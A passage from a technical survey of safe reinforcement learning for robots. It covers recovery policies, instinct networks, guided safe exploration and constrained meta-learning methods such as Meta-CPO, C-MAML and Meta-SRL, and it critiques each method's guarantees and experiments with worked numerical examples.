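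A recovery policy can learn from demonstrations instead of accidents. For *SEVI*, human operators demonstrated recoveries by steering robots back when they were close to failing, 150 times for each simulated task and 200 times for inserting a real USB plug. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained recovery policies for simulated legged robots by removing the reward for moving forward and starting the robots in awkward positions, so that they learned to survive near a normal pose. This took 3 to 10 million steps per robot, but the training didn't depend on where the robot would later have to go.

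### An instinct that overrides the learner

Recovery RL either accepts an action or replaces it. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, use a second network, the instinct, that can blend its own action with the learner's:

$$a = m\,a_{\text{learner}} + (1-m)\,a_{\text{instinct}}$$

The instinct chooses both its own action and $m$, which lies between 0 and 1. Blending its action with the learner's can be unsafe. For example, if the learner steers left around an obstacle and the instinct steers right, an $m$ of 0.5 sends the robot straight into it. The instinct can learn to avoid such combinations because it receives the learner's action as an input.

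Grbic and Risi first train a policy to reach goals in an environment without hazards. They then freeze this policy, add hazards, and train the instinct to keep the policy out of them. Accidents do no harm at this stage. Finally, they freeze the instinct and pair it with a new, random policy on a different task.

If the instinct only had to avoid hazards, it could simply block every action. Grbic and Risi discourage this through the instinct's reward:

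$$r_{\text{instinct}} = (1 - hH)\, m\, r_t\, D$$

$h$ is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and $r_t$ is the progress towards the goal on that step. $H$ is set to 100 and $D$ to 15. If the robot gets 0.01 closer to the goal outside a hazard, the instinct's reward is 0.15 if it leaves the learner in full control and 0 if it takes over completely. Inside a hazard, leaving the learner in full control gives the instinct a reward of −14.85 for the same progress.

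Because these terms are multiplied, an instinct in full control ($m = 0$) receives no penalty for staying in a hazard. The instinct can also receive a large positive reward if the robot moves away from the goal while in a hazard, because $r_t$ is then negative. The formula still worked in training, probably because the frozen policy nearly always moved the robot toward the goal. A separate penalty for each step in a hazard would avoid both problems.

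Grbic and Risi tested the instinct in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move among hazards. They trained the instinct on a task with 24 hazards, where a robot had to reach a series of goals. They then used it to protect new policies that had to press the right buttons or push a box. They compared these with unprotected policies that started from scratch and with policies that had themselves been trained on the goal task. They ran each experiment ten times.

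On the button task, the median run with an instinct had 608 violations over about 64,500 practice episodes, or fewer than one per hundred. Ordinary pre-training also reduced violations compared with starting from scratch, but by much less than the instinct did. On the box task, the instinct kept the learner almost entirely out of hazards. Rewards were broadly similar, though on the button task the robot with the instinct moved more cautiously and earned slightly less. It could also get stuck when hazards blocked its path.

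Unlike Recovery RL's experiments, these involved a real change of task, but the robot, the type of hazard and the way the robot sensed hazards stayed the same. The pre-trained policy was also a fairly weak baseline, since it was trained with only a fixed penalty for entering hazards and no limit on total cost.

### A guide that explores without a goal

An instinct only has to correct the learner. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, train a protective policy, called the safe guide, that can also collect useful experience. The guide trains on a source task that has a safety cost but no task reward. It receives a bonus for how far it moves at each step and another for varying its actions, and it has to keep its expected cost under a limit. Engineers can then reuse it for many different goals.

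Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is feasible on the source task is also feasible on the target task under three conditions:

- The two tasks have the same actions.
- The target task's cost limit is no stricter than the source task's.
- Information that the guide doesn't receive, such as the position of the goal, makes no difference to expected cost.

The theorem's last condition applies to every policy on the target task, which is too strong. A robot heading for a goal behind a hazard runs more risk than one heading for a goal on open ground, even from the same starting point. But the proof needs this condition only for policies that ignore the goal, as the guide does, so the theorem can still hold for the guide, though it doesn't cover the learner.

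The learner, or student, is a new policy with its own reward. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, this reward is

$$r' = r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s)$$

The weight $\beta$ grows when the student exceeds its cost limit and shrinks when the student stays within the limit. If the guide would brake with probability 0.9 and accelerate with probability 0.01, the extra term favours braking over accelerating by $4.5\beta$, which is 9 at $\beta = 2$ but only 0.045 at $\beta = 0.01$. So the student copies the guide while its own behaviour is unsafe, and focuses on the task once it reliably stays within the limit.

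Until then, the student needs protection. In the more successful version, called control-switch, the student starts each episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe interaction and stays in control until the end. This suits the Safety Gym tasks that Yang and colleagues used, which allowed an expected cost of up to 5, 8 or 25. A robot that must avoid even its first collision would need a critic to trigger the switch earlier, as in Recovery RL.

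Yang and colleagues tested three navigation tasks with ten random seeds each. In the hardest task, the positions of the goal and all the obstacles changed every episode. With control-switch, the agent stayed within its safety limit throughout training in all three tasks. The only other method to do so relied on an expert that had already learned the target task. Unlike the student trained with the guide, the student this method produced was not safe on its own.

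Copying the guide and sharing control with it both mattered. The student broke the limit early in training when it collected all the data itself. Training was safe when the guide collected all the data, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and optimal. Reducing the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule also failed to keep training safe in the two harder tasks.

These comparisons leave out any accidents during the guide's own training, which are assumed to be harmless. Yang and colleagues argue that reusing the guide spreads the burden of training it over many tasks. They also warn that the guide may offer no useful protection if the safety cost or the robot's typical movements change.

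### Retraining a single policy

The simplest alternative is to train one policy under a cost limit on the source task, then continue training it under a cost limit on the target task. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated robots that had to travel down a cluttered hallway using a camera. The obstacles were walls in the source task and poles or moving human figures in the target tasks. One robot, Point, could control its speed and direction directly, while the four-legged Doggo had to learn to walk.

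The table compares the pre-trained policies, before any further training, with policies trained from scratch on the target task. The cost limit comes to about 10 for an episode of the maximum 1,000 steps.

| Robot and obstacles | Cost, from scratch | Cost, transferred | Reward, from scratch | Reward, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 0.4 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 756 |
| Point, humans | 16 | 5.5 | 1,040 | 935 |
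| Doggo, poles | 1.8 | 3.1 | 800 | 877 |
| Doggo, humans | 2.2 | 3.9 | 965 | 946 |

Knight and Achiam conclude that the transferred agents do nearly as well as those trained from scratch. That is true of three rows of the table, but the Point robot's cost among poles was a hundred times the limit. If each step in contact with a pole costs 1, the robot was touching one for almost the whole episode. They do warn that a transferred agent can get stuck between poles because it has never encountered round obstacles.

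In their results for further training with Doggo, the transferred robot accumulated much less cost over all its training on the target tasks than one that started from scratch. They attribute this mostly to the similarity between the source and target tasks.

Yang and colleagues had much less success with this approach. In their experiments, constrained pre-training did not make learning safe and sometimes made the final policy worse, although it helped one of the two algorithms a lot in the easiest task. The results may differ because the tasks changed in different ways. Knight and Achiam kept the reward for moving forward and changed the obstacles, so the old policy was already close to what the robot needed. Yang and colleagues replaced a reward for movement with a reward for reaching a goal, so the agent had to change its behaviour, with no second policy to keep it safe in the meantime.

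Retraining a single policy is therefore reasonable when the desired behaviour hardly changes and the new environment resembles the old one. Experiments better support using a separate protective policy when the goal is new.

### When the protective policy is poorly trained

A protective policy can also be unreliable for no obvious reason. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert trained four safety policies for pole balancing in the same way but with different random seeds, and the policies differed widely in how many mistakes they let through.

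Their safety policy earns 1 point for every step it spends in a stable region and nothing elsewhere. If it takes $T$ steps to get back to that region and then stays there, its discounted total is $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent can calculate $T$ from the critic's estimate. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of 50 means about 69 steps. To be cautious, the agent averages the worst 10 percent of the outcomes the critic predicts. In their preferred setting for pole balancing, the safety policy takes over when the estimated time to get back to the stable region exceeds 70 steps, and hands back control when the estimate for the exploring policy's action falls below 30 steps.

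They also tested a simulated drone, which made at most seven mistakes in any training run. Both systems made far fewer mistakes than agents that ignored safety. The drone reached almost as many goals as it did without protection. On the pole-balancing task, however, the success rate fell from about 98 to 70 percent, partly because some goals lay close to the edge of the permitted area.

Before a typical failure, the safety policy's critics disagreed sharply, which suggests that the policy had trained too little on those states. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* proposes using this disagreement to trigger the switch and continuing to train the safety policy during exploration. An engineer could also test several safety policies in simulation and discard the bad ones, provided the simulator includes the situations that cause trouble.

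### A guide that stands still

Suppose a wheeled robot's guide always stands still. If the robot starts outside every hazard, its cost is zero, so the guide is feasible under any cost limit. It meets the conditions of Yang and colleagues' theorem, just as a useful guide does. But it collects data only from the starting positions, and a student that copies it also learns to stand still.

Random movement covers ground slowly. A robot that steps left or right with equal probability has the most varied behaviour possible with two actions, but after 1,000 steps it is typically only about 32 steps from where it started. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that a guide trained without the movement bonus was safe but explored only a small area, and its student needed more experience to perform well. Adding the bonus helped, although a robot could also earn it by driving in circles.

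Standing still can also be dangerous. Under control-switch, the guide takes over after the student has entered a hazard. If the hazard adds a cost of 1 per step and the robot enters it on step 400 of 1,000, a guide that stops there adds a cost of about 600. So a guide that is safe from the starting states can still fail to get the robot out of a hazard. For a drone in flight or a cart balancing a pole, doing nothing leads to failure even from the starting states.

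A recovery policy needs to explore less, because the task policy does that. The policies in *SafeExplorer* are designed to keep the agent almost still. But a recovery policy that takes control too readily can stop the agent from learning. When Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues made the safety policy take over at 30 steps instead of 70, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached very few of its goals.

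In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present SOOPER, a method that explores optimistically using a probabilistic dynamics model and falls back on a conservative policy when a pessimistic assessment indicates that it should. They prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning and converges to an optimal policy. The conservative policy can come from a simulator or old data, and it doesn't have to be good at the task.

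## Meta-policies trained for safety across many tasks

Researchers train a safe meta-policy on many tasks to try to build protection into the agent's starting behaviour, whereas a recovery policy or a guide is separate from the agent it protects. Li and colleagues define a safe meta-policy as one that, once adapted to a new task, should earn reward and satisfy that task's safety constraints. This definition does not cover how the agent behaves before it has finished adapting.

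### Why a cost penalty is not enough

MAML, the standard method for learning a starting policy, updates that policy with an average of the gradients from its training tasks. An average of safe changes can be unsafe, so adding a cost penalty to MAML's loss, the simplest approach, may not keep the policy safe.

A delivery robot's policy might have two parameters, its speed in corridors and its speed at corners. Building A has crowded corridors, where the robot must stay below 1 metre per second. Building B has blind corners, where the same limit applies. The robot starts at 0.9 metres per second everywhere, which is safe in both buildings. Adapting to building A raises only its corner speed, to 3 metres per second, and adapting to building B raises only its corridor speed, also to 3. Each adapted policy is safe in its own building, but their average is 1.95 metres per second everywhere, which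 is unsafe in both.

A penalty discourages this only if its weight is high enough. If a higher corner speed earns 10 extra points in building A and adds 4 units of cost in building B, a penalty weight of 2 still leaves a net gain of 2 points, so training raises the speed. A weight of 3 would prevent that, but it could make the robot needlessly slow in a building where 4 units of cost are well within the limit.

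MAML has to compute how a change in the starting policy affects the adapted policy. This is fairly easy when adaptation is a plain gradient step. Replacing the penalty with a real constraint makes it harder, because each step is then a constrained optimisation problem, and the effect depends on which constraints limit the step.

### Constrained policy optimization

Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, address both problems with a method called Meta-CPO. They build it on constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. From parameters $\theta$, a CPO step chooses new parameters $\theta'$ by solving

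$$\max_{\theta'}\; g^\top(\theta'-\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) - d + a^\top(\theta'-\theta) \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta'-\theta)^\top H(\theta'-\theta) \le \delta$$

Here $g$ and $a$ are the gradients of reward and cost. The first constraint keeps the predicted cost within the limit $d$. The second defines a trust region, which keeps the new policy close to the old one, where the predictions are reasonably accurate. The matrix $H$ converts a change in parameters into the approximate Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies' action probabilities. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

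Reward and cost are complicated functions of the policy's parameters. CPO replaces them with linear approximations, which makes the problem convex, so a solver can reliably find its best solution. The approximations can be wrong, so CPO then checks the proposed step and shrinks it if the new policy breaks a constraint.

Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the limit. CPO then ignores reward and lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows. For example, if the robot in the corridor has a limit of 10 and brakes 1 metre before the wall, its expected cost is 12. Each extra metre of braking distance lowers the cost by 4, so the robot needs to brake at 1.5 metres. If the trust region allows a change of 0.3 metres per step, the first step takes it to 1.3 metres and a cost of 10.8, and the second to 1.5 metres and a cost of 10. The robot therefore has to drive with two infeasible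 policies before CPO finds a feasible one.

### Learning through the constrained step

The same example shows why CPO is hard to differentiate. A robot that starts at 1 metre moves to 1.3, and one that starts at 1.01 moves to 1.31, so the derivative of the final position with respect to the starting position is 1. But robots that start at 1.3 and 1.31 metres both move to 1.5, where the cost limit stops them, so the derivative drops to 0.

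Cho and Sun calculate these derivatives with differentiable convex optimisation. The solution of a convex problem satisfies a known set of equations, which also determine which constraints are active. Differentiating those equations gives a linear system, and solving it shows how the updated policy changes with the starting policy.

In each round of training, they sample five tasks and take five CPO steps on each. Let $\phi_i^k$ be the parameters for task $i$ after $k$ steps, with $\phi_i^0 = \theta$. With $N$ tasks and $K$ steps per task, the gradient of the average reward objective $F$ is

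$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\prod_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{d\phi_i^{k+1}}{d\phi_i^{k}}\Big)\, g_i(\phi_i^K)$$

They calculate the gradient of the average cost objective $G$ the same way. The outer update is then another CPO step, which changes $\theta$ to increase $F$ while keeping the predicted value of $G$ within its limit. Each inner step uses one task's limit, but the outer constraint applies to the average cost over the sampled tasks.

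Cho and Sun argue that the updated meta-policy performs at least as well as the average adapted policy, and that the same reasoning applies to cost. Taken literally, the claim can't hold in general. Suppose one task gives a point for turning left and another gives a point for turning right. A policy that turns each way half the time averages 0.5 points. A small adaptation step could raise that to 0.6 on each task, but no single policy can average more than 0.5 over both tasks without adapting.

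The implementation also weakens CPO's guarantee. The software for differentiating through the solver can't handle many parameters, so Cho and Sun used policy networks with hidden layers of only 32 and 16 units. They also had to replace the KL trust region with a limit on the plain distance between parameters. The same distance can produce very different changes in behaviour. If a policy draws its steering angle from a normal distribution, shifting the mean by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 when the standard deviation is 1, but 0.5 when it is 0.1. Cho and Sun acknowledge that replacing the trust region can compromise steady improvement, and that their method is unstable on high-dimensional tasks.

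### Meta-CPO's experiments

Cho and Sun tested Meta-CPO on three simulated navigation tasks. Their test tasks had larger circles or more obstacles than almost any of the training tasks:

| Task | Safety rule | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle: run in a circle | Stay between the walls | Radius 1.0–1.5 | Radius 2.0–2.5, with walls closer relative to the circle |
| Car-Circle-Hazard: drive in a circle | Stay between the walls and avoid hazards | Radius 0.7–1.0, 3–7 hazards | Radius 1.2–1.5, 7–12 hazards |
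| Point-Button: press the goal button | Avoid the other buttons and hazards | 3–6 buttons and 3–6 hazards | 6–10 buttons and 6–10 hazards |

Cho and Sun compared Meta-CPO with ordinary CPO, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and a meta-learned version of TRPO, using three random seeds for each method. TRPO is similar to CPO but has no safety constraint. It earned high rewards but broke the cost limit by a wide margin, and CPO was unstable during testing. In Car-Circle-Hazard, Cho and Sun also lowered the cost limit from 10 in training to 5 in testing. Meta-CPO adapted to the stricter limit, while the other methods were unstable or failed to meet it.

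These results are encouraging for tasks outside the training range. But the evidence is average cost curves from three seeds, which can't show whether a few test tasks were much more dangerous than the rest.

### A constraint on the starting policy

Meta-CPO's outer constraint applies to policies that have already adapted. C-MAML, introduced in *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues, 2024), also requires the meta-policy's own average cost before adaptation to stay within the limit. A critic shared by all the tasks estimates that cost.

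To save computation, Daaboul and colleagues use a first-order version of MAML, which assumes that any change in the starting policy carries over in full to the adapted policy. In the corridor example, this assumption is right for the step from 1 metre to 1.3 metres but wrong for the step to 1.5 metres. They recognise that the approximation discards useful information, and added the constraint on the starting policy partly to compensate.

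The researchers tested C-MAML on 106 layouts in which a robot had to reach a goal past ten hazards and ten vases. Costs stayed closer to the limit of 5 with the extra constraint and its critic than without them, though both versions sometimes exceeded it. An ordinary pre-trained policy and a MAML policy without constraints adapted faster but had higher costs. They appear to have used the same 106 layouts for training and fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about performance on unfamiliar layouts.

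### Learning where to start and how fast to move

Khattar and colleagues' method, Meta-SRL, does not differentiate through the adaptation steps. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the agent runs CRPO on each. CRPO is an existing algorithm for CMDPs that improves reward while the constraints hold and otherwise lowers a cost that is over its limit. After each task, an online learner uses the result to choose a better starting policy and learning rate for the next.

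This works because CRPO's guarantee depends on where it starts. Let $\pi_t^*$ be an optimal policy for task $t$, $\pi_{t,0}$ the starting policy, and $\hat\pi_t$ the policy that CRPO returns after $M$ steps with learning rate $\alpha$. If the algorithm knows the exact value of every action, then

$$J_r(\pi_t^*) - \mathbb{E}[J_r(\hat\pi_t)] \;\le\; \frac{2D_t}{\alpha M} + \frac{4\alpha\, c_{\max}^2 |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

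where $c_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or cost on one step. The same expression bounds how far the expected cost exceeds its limit. $D_t$ is the average KL divergence of the starting policy from the optimal one, over the states that the optimal policy visits. A start closer to the optimal policy makes $D_t$ smaller. With the best learning rate, the whole bound is proportional to $\sqrt{D_t/M}$.

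Khattar and colleagues define task similarity as the smallest average distance that any single starting policy $\phi$ could achieve over all $T$ tasks:

$$D^{*2} = \min_\phi \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t^* \,\|\, \phi)\big]$$

Here $\nu_t^*$ is the distribution of states that the optimal policy visits. Despite the name, a smaller value means more similar tasks. For example, the tasks might differ only in which way the robot should turn at a junction. If left is correct for half of them, the best starting policy turns each way half the time, and $D^{*2}$ is 0.69. If left is correct for nine tasks in ten, the best starting policy turns left 90 percent of the time, and the value falls to 0.33. It reaches 0 if left is always correct.

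If the learner could see each task's optimal policy afterwards, and knew $D^*$ in advance, both the task-averaged optimality gap and the task-averaged constraint violation would be at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T} + D^{*2}}$$

The optimality gap is the reward the returned policies lose compared with the optimal ones. Adding tasks shrinks the first term under the square root but can't remove the second. If the tasks need different behaviour, only more learning on each task brings the bound towards zero.

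### What the estimates need

In practice, the learner never sees the optimal policies. Khattar and colleagues use the policies that CRPO returns instead, and estimate which states they visit with DualDICE, a method that corrects for the fact that many earlier policies collected the data. The bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\Big(\hat{D}^{*2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\mathcal{E}_T}{T}\Big)}$$

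where $\hat{D}^*$ is the similarity of the returned policies and $\mathcal{E}_T$ is the total estimation error. That error has three sources: the returned policies choose different actions from the optimal ones, they visit different states, and DualDICE estimates those visits imperfectly. Learning from more tasks also helps more slowly. Ignoring constants, $\log T/T$ falls to 0.01 after about 650 tasks, but $1/\sqrt{T}$ takes 10,000.

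The estimates are least reliable when adaptation is short, because after a few steps the returned policies may all still resemble the starting policy, making very different tasks look similar. The error term covers this in theory, but the learner can't observe that term.

The guarantee also requires the starting policy to give every action some minimum probability in every state, because otherwise it might rule out an action that turns out to be optimal. This is awkward for safety, because the robot must sometimes try dangerous actions. With a minimum of 1 percent, it would accelerate towards the wall at least once in every hundred decisions, on average.

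The bound is also too large to guarantee much over a short adaptation. In a grid of 16 squares with four actions, costs of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the total discounted cost can never exceed 10, so a bound above 10 guarantees nothing. Even with the best learning rate, CRPO needs about 28,000 steps to bring the bound below 10 if it starts from random actions, and about 2,200 if the starting policy already chooses the optimal action 90 percent of the time.

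Khattar and colleagues also give a faster rate, proportional to $M^{-3/4}$, for a version that adapts its learning rates and allows the best starting policy to change over time. This rate doesn't seem to follow from the single-task bound, because no choice of learning rate makes that bound shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{M}$.

### Meta-SRL's experiments

The experiments used far fewer steps than the theory needs. Khattar and colleagues tested four simulated environments:

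- In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid without falling into holes. It trained on 10 tasks, then had 8 steps of five episodes each on the test task.
- In Acrobot, it swings up a two-link arm without letting either link move in a forbidden direction. It trained on 50 tasks and had 5 steps on the test task.
- In Half-Cheetah, a running robot has to match a target speed while keeping its head near a set height. It trained on 100 tasks.
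- In Humanoid, a walking robot has to move in a given direction while keeping its arms near set angles. It trained on 250 tasks.

The baselines for Meta-SRL were random initialization, a policy from one earlier task, and two ways of averaging earlier policies equally. In Frozen Lake, Meta-SRL instead gives each earlier policy more weight in the states it visited often. If one policy visited a junction 90 times and turned left, and another visited it 10 times and turned right, equal averaging makes both turns equally likely, while Meta-SRL favours left by nine to one.

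When tasks differed a lot, Meta-SRL earned more reward and met the cost limits sooner than the alternatives. Starting from the policy learned on one earlier task earned high rewards in Acrobot and Half-Cheetah but didn't meet the cost limits in time. When tasks were similar, this simpler approach did about as well as Meta-SRL in most environments. This supports the theory, since a policy from a nearly identical task is already a good starting point.

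The Humanoid results are harder to interpret because the appendix gives the same range of walking directions for both the similar and the dissimilar tasks. The limits on head height and arm angles also test an agent's ability to satisfy a constraint more than its ability to avoid an accident.

### Ninety safe tasks and ten dangerous ones

Meta-CPO, C-MAML and Meta-SRL all use a cost averaged over tasks in training or in their guarantees. Suppose the limit is 10, and a robot's expected cost is 5 on ninety tasks and 40 on the other ten. The average is

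$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 40 = 8.5$$

The robot meets the limit on average but exceeds it fourfold on a tenth of its tasks. If an engineer deploys it on ten random tasks, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is dangerous.

An average cost of 8.5 provides little reassurance by itself. If costs can't be negative, up to 85 percent of the tasks could still have a cost of 10 or more. Training won't necessarily fix the dangerous tasks either. Because the average is already below the limit, the averaged constraint doesn't push the meta-policy to lower their costs, and the reward objective may even raise them.

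Adaptation can still help, because CPO and CRPO use each task's own limit once the agent is learning that task. But an agent that starts at a cost of 40 must reduce it a lot to meet the limit, and it incurs that cost on the real task.

Reporting the highest cost over all the test tasks would reveal the problem, since it would be 40 instead of 8.5. Xu and Zhu plot this maximum in their later comparison.

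### A safe policy reached by unsafe steps

An agent may do a lot of harm while adapting to a new task, even if every adapted policy is safe. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that Cho and Sun aim to make the adapted policy satisfy the new task's constraints but do not address safe exploration during the test phase.

Meta-SRL's guarantee has a similar gap, because it covers the returned policy's expected cost but not the agent's average cost while learning. The proof calculates the expected cost as an average over the steps on which CRPO was improving reward, which it does only when its estimated costs are within a tolerance of their limits. This average leaves out the steps on which CRPO was reducing an excessive cost, and these can make up half of the total. If 50 policies from the reward-improving steps each have a cost of 0.3 and 50 from the cost-reducing steps each have a cost of 5, the returned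 policy's expected cost is 0.3, but the agent's average cost while learning is 2.65.

Daaboul and colleagues published logs that show this happening. They fine-tuned three starting policies on two randomly chosen layouts, with a limit of 5, and recorded the average cost before adaptation and after each of ten updates. On one layout, C-MAML stayed close to the limit and never went above 6. The other layout was much harder:

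| Starting policy | Measurements above the limit, out of 11 | Highest cost | Final cost | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MAML | 10 | 31.2 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Ordinary pre-training | 11 | 60.0 | 37.1 | 0.06 |
| Random | 1 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.53 |

C-MAML's final policy earned the most reward of any final policy and incurred zero cost, but all ten policies before it broke the cost limit. The random start incurred less than a tenth of C-MAML's total cost, mainly because it made little progress towards the goal. These results come from two layouts, which are too few for a general conclusion.

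### From new methods to baselines

Later researchers have mostly used these methods as baselines. Xu and Zhu compared their method with Meta-CPO, a meta-learned version of CRPO, and MAML with a cost penalty. They tested on Point-Circle and Point-Button, which Cho and Sun had used, and on several walking and running robots. They report better rewards, strict compliance with the safety limits, and up to 70 percent faster training and 50 percent faster testing. Much of Meta-CPO's computation goes into differentiating through the solver, which Xu and Zhu's method avoids by calculating the adapted policy with a formula.

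*All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) uses Meta-SRL as a baseline on Frozen Lake, Acrobot, Half-Cheetah and a hopping robot. It treats choosing the next starting policy as its own reinforcement learning problem, so the learner can reuse old data when making that choice.

Li and colleagues left Meta-CPO, Meta-SRL and Xu and Zhu's method out of their 2026 experiments because they couldn't get them to perform satisfactorily within the interaction budget. They suggest the methods may need too much data. All three adapt by optimising policy parameters, which typically requires fresh runs with each new policy.

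## Meta-policies that stay safe at every step of adaptation

An agent with anytime safety never runs an infeasible policy on the target task, even while adapting. Two recent methods provably have this property. Xu and Zhu assume that the agent can evaluate rewards and costs on the new task, and they limit how far each update can move the policy. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the agent doesn't know which task it faces. Their agent starts with a cautious policy and gradually mixes in a better one while checking that the results match its predictions.

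### Updates that keep cost under a ceiling

Xu and Zhu's update uses advantages. The reward advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the extra reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy, compared with following that policy straight away. The cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is the same quantity for cost. Starting from a policy $\pi_\phi$, each update solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] - \lambda D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\phi)$$

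$$\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_\phi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] + \lambda_c D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\phi) \le d + \delta_c$$

The averages are over the states the old policy visits and the actions the new one chooses. A designer who wants strict safety sets the tolerance $\delta_c$ to zero.

The two KL terms compensate for an error in the advantages, which are measured under the old policy. A robot that accelerates more often will reach speeds it rarely reached before, and the advantages don't account for that change. The left side of the constraint is an upper bound on the new policy's true cost if $\lambda_c$ is large enough, and the objective never overstates the gain in reward if $\lambda$ is large enough.

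These two facts are enough to prove anytime safety. Suppose the current policy has an expected cost of 8 and the limit is 10. If the agent keeps this policy, the average advantages and the KL divergence are all zero, so the ceiling is 8 and the problem has at least one solution. Any solution has a ceiling of at most 10, so its true cost is also at most 10. Keeping the policy also gives an objective of zero, so the best solution scores at least zero and its reward can't be lower than before. The new policy is within the limit, so the same argument applies to the next update. By contrast, CPO's linear approximation of the cost can be too low, so CPO has to check each step afterwards.

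With one safety cost, the solution is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - u\,A_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right), \qquad \eta = \lambda + (1-\gamma)\,u\,\lambda_c$$

The multiplier $u$ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of safety cost. It is zero if the limit doesn't affect the update. Each safety cost has its own multiplier, so the agent has to search for only one number per constraint, however large its policy network is.

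For example, suppose a robot drives fast or slowly with equal probability, and its choice doesn't affect which state it is in later. Driving fast earns 2 more points per step and adds 1 more unit of cost. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda_c = 10$, the update depends on how far the old policy's cost is below the limit:

| Room below the limit | $u$ | $\eta$ | New probability of driving fast | Rise in expected cost |
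|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 or more | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 3.8 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0 |

A tighter limit makes speed less attractive and also makes the whole step smaller, because $\eta$ grows with $u$. With 1.5 units of room, the robot uses 1.2 and keeps the rest as a reserve against error. The next update has only 0.3 units of room, so the robot slows its approach as it nears the limit.

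The guarantee depends on accurate advantages. If driving fast actually adds 2 units of cost per step instead of 1, the update in the middle row raises the expected cost by 2.4 and breaks the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that the guarantee of safe exploration assumes the test task is known. An agent on a real robot would have to estimate the advantages from its own runs and leave a margin for errors in those estimates.

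### Training the starting policy on its worst task

The proof needs a feasible first policy, and meta-training has to supply it. Xu and Zhu choose the meta-policy by solving

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[J_{r,i}(\pi_i')\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c,i}(\pi_\phi) \le d_i + \delta_c \ \text{ for every task } i$$

where $\pi_i'$ is the policy after one update on task $i$. The objective rewards a meta-policy for how well it performs after adapting, as in MAML, but the constraint applies before adaptation and to each task separately. Because the adapted policy has an explicit formula, training can work out how it depends on the meta-policy without computing second derivatives.

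Ni and Kamgarpour explain that each iteration of this training uses the cost gradient from the task with the largest violation. If ninety tasks are safe and ten are dangerous, training therefore corrects for a dangerous one, whereas a constraint on the average across tasks might not correct for any of the ten.

However, training can only check the tasks it samples. Suppose an engineer tests the finished meta-policy on 100 fresh tasks and finds no violation. If the policy would cause a violation on 3 percent of all tasks, the test would still find none about one time in twenty, so it can rule out common dangers but not rare ones.

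### The price of strict safety

The ceiling on cost rises with the distance between the old policy and the new one, so a cautious agent may be unable to reach the best policy for its task even if that policy is feasible. Xu and Zhu measure this problem by how different the tasks are. Let $R$ be the largest KL divergence between any task's best policy and a shared starting policy. Their theorem bounds the violation after adaptation on every task by

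$$J_{c,i}(\pi_i') - d_i \le 2\lambda_c R - b$$

The designer chooses $b$ between 0 and $2\lambda_c R$ and sets the tolerance $\delta_c$ equal to the right side. The theorem also bounds how far the adapted policies' average reward can fall below that of the best policies whose costs stay at least $b$ below their limits. This bound grows with the average difference between tasks.

At $b = 2\lambda_c R$, the adapted policies never exceed the cost limit, but they are compared with policies that stay at least $2\lambda_c R$ below it. At $b = 0$, they are compared with the true optimum, but they may exceed the limit by up to $2\lambda_c R$. For example, if $\lambda_c = 10$, $R = 0.05$ and the limit is 10, then $2\lambda_c R = 1$. The designer can either demand strict safety and compare the adapted policies with policies that cost at most 9, or allow a cost of up to 11 and compare them with the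 best policies that cost at most 10.

The comparison with each task's own best policy follows *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation* (Xu and Zhu, 2024), which did not include safety constraints. This standard is demanding because a single policy usually cannot match the best policy for every task.

In theory, though, $\lambda_c$ is usually far larger than 10. It contains the factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 180 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 19,800 at $\gamma = 0.99$. With weights this large, the margin needed for strict safety can exceed the whole cost limit unless the tasks have almost identical solutions. A smaller weight allows larger steps, but then the ceiling may fall below the true cost.

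### Cost and computing time in the experiments

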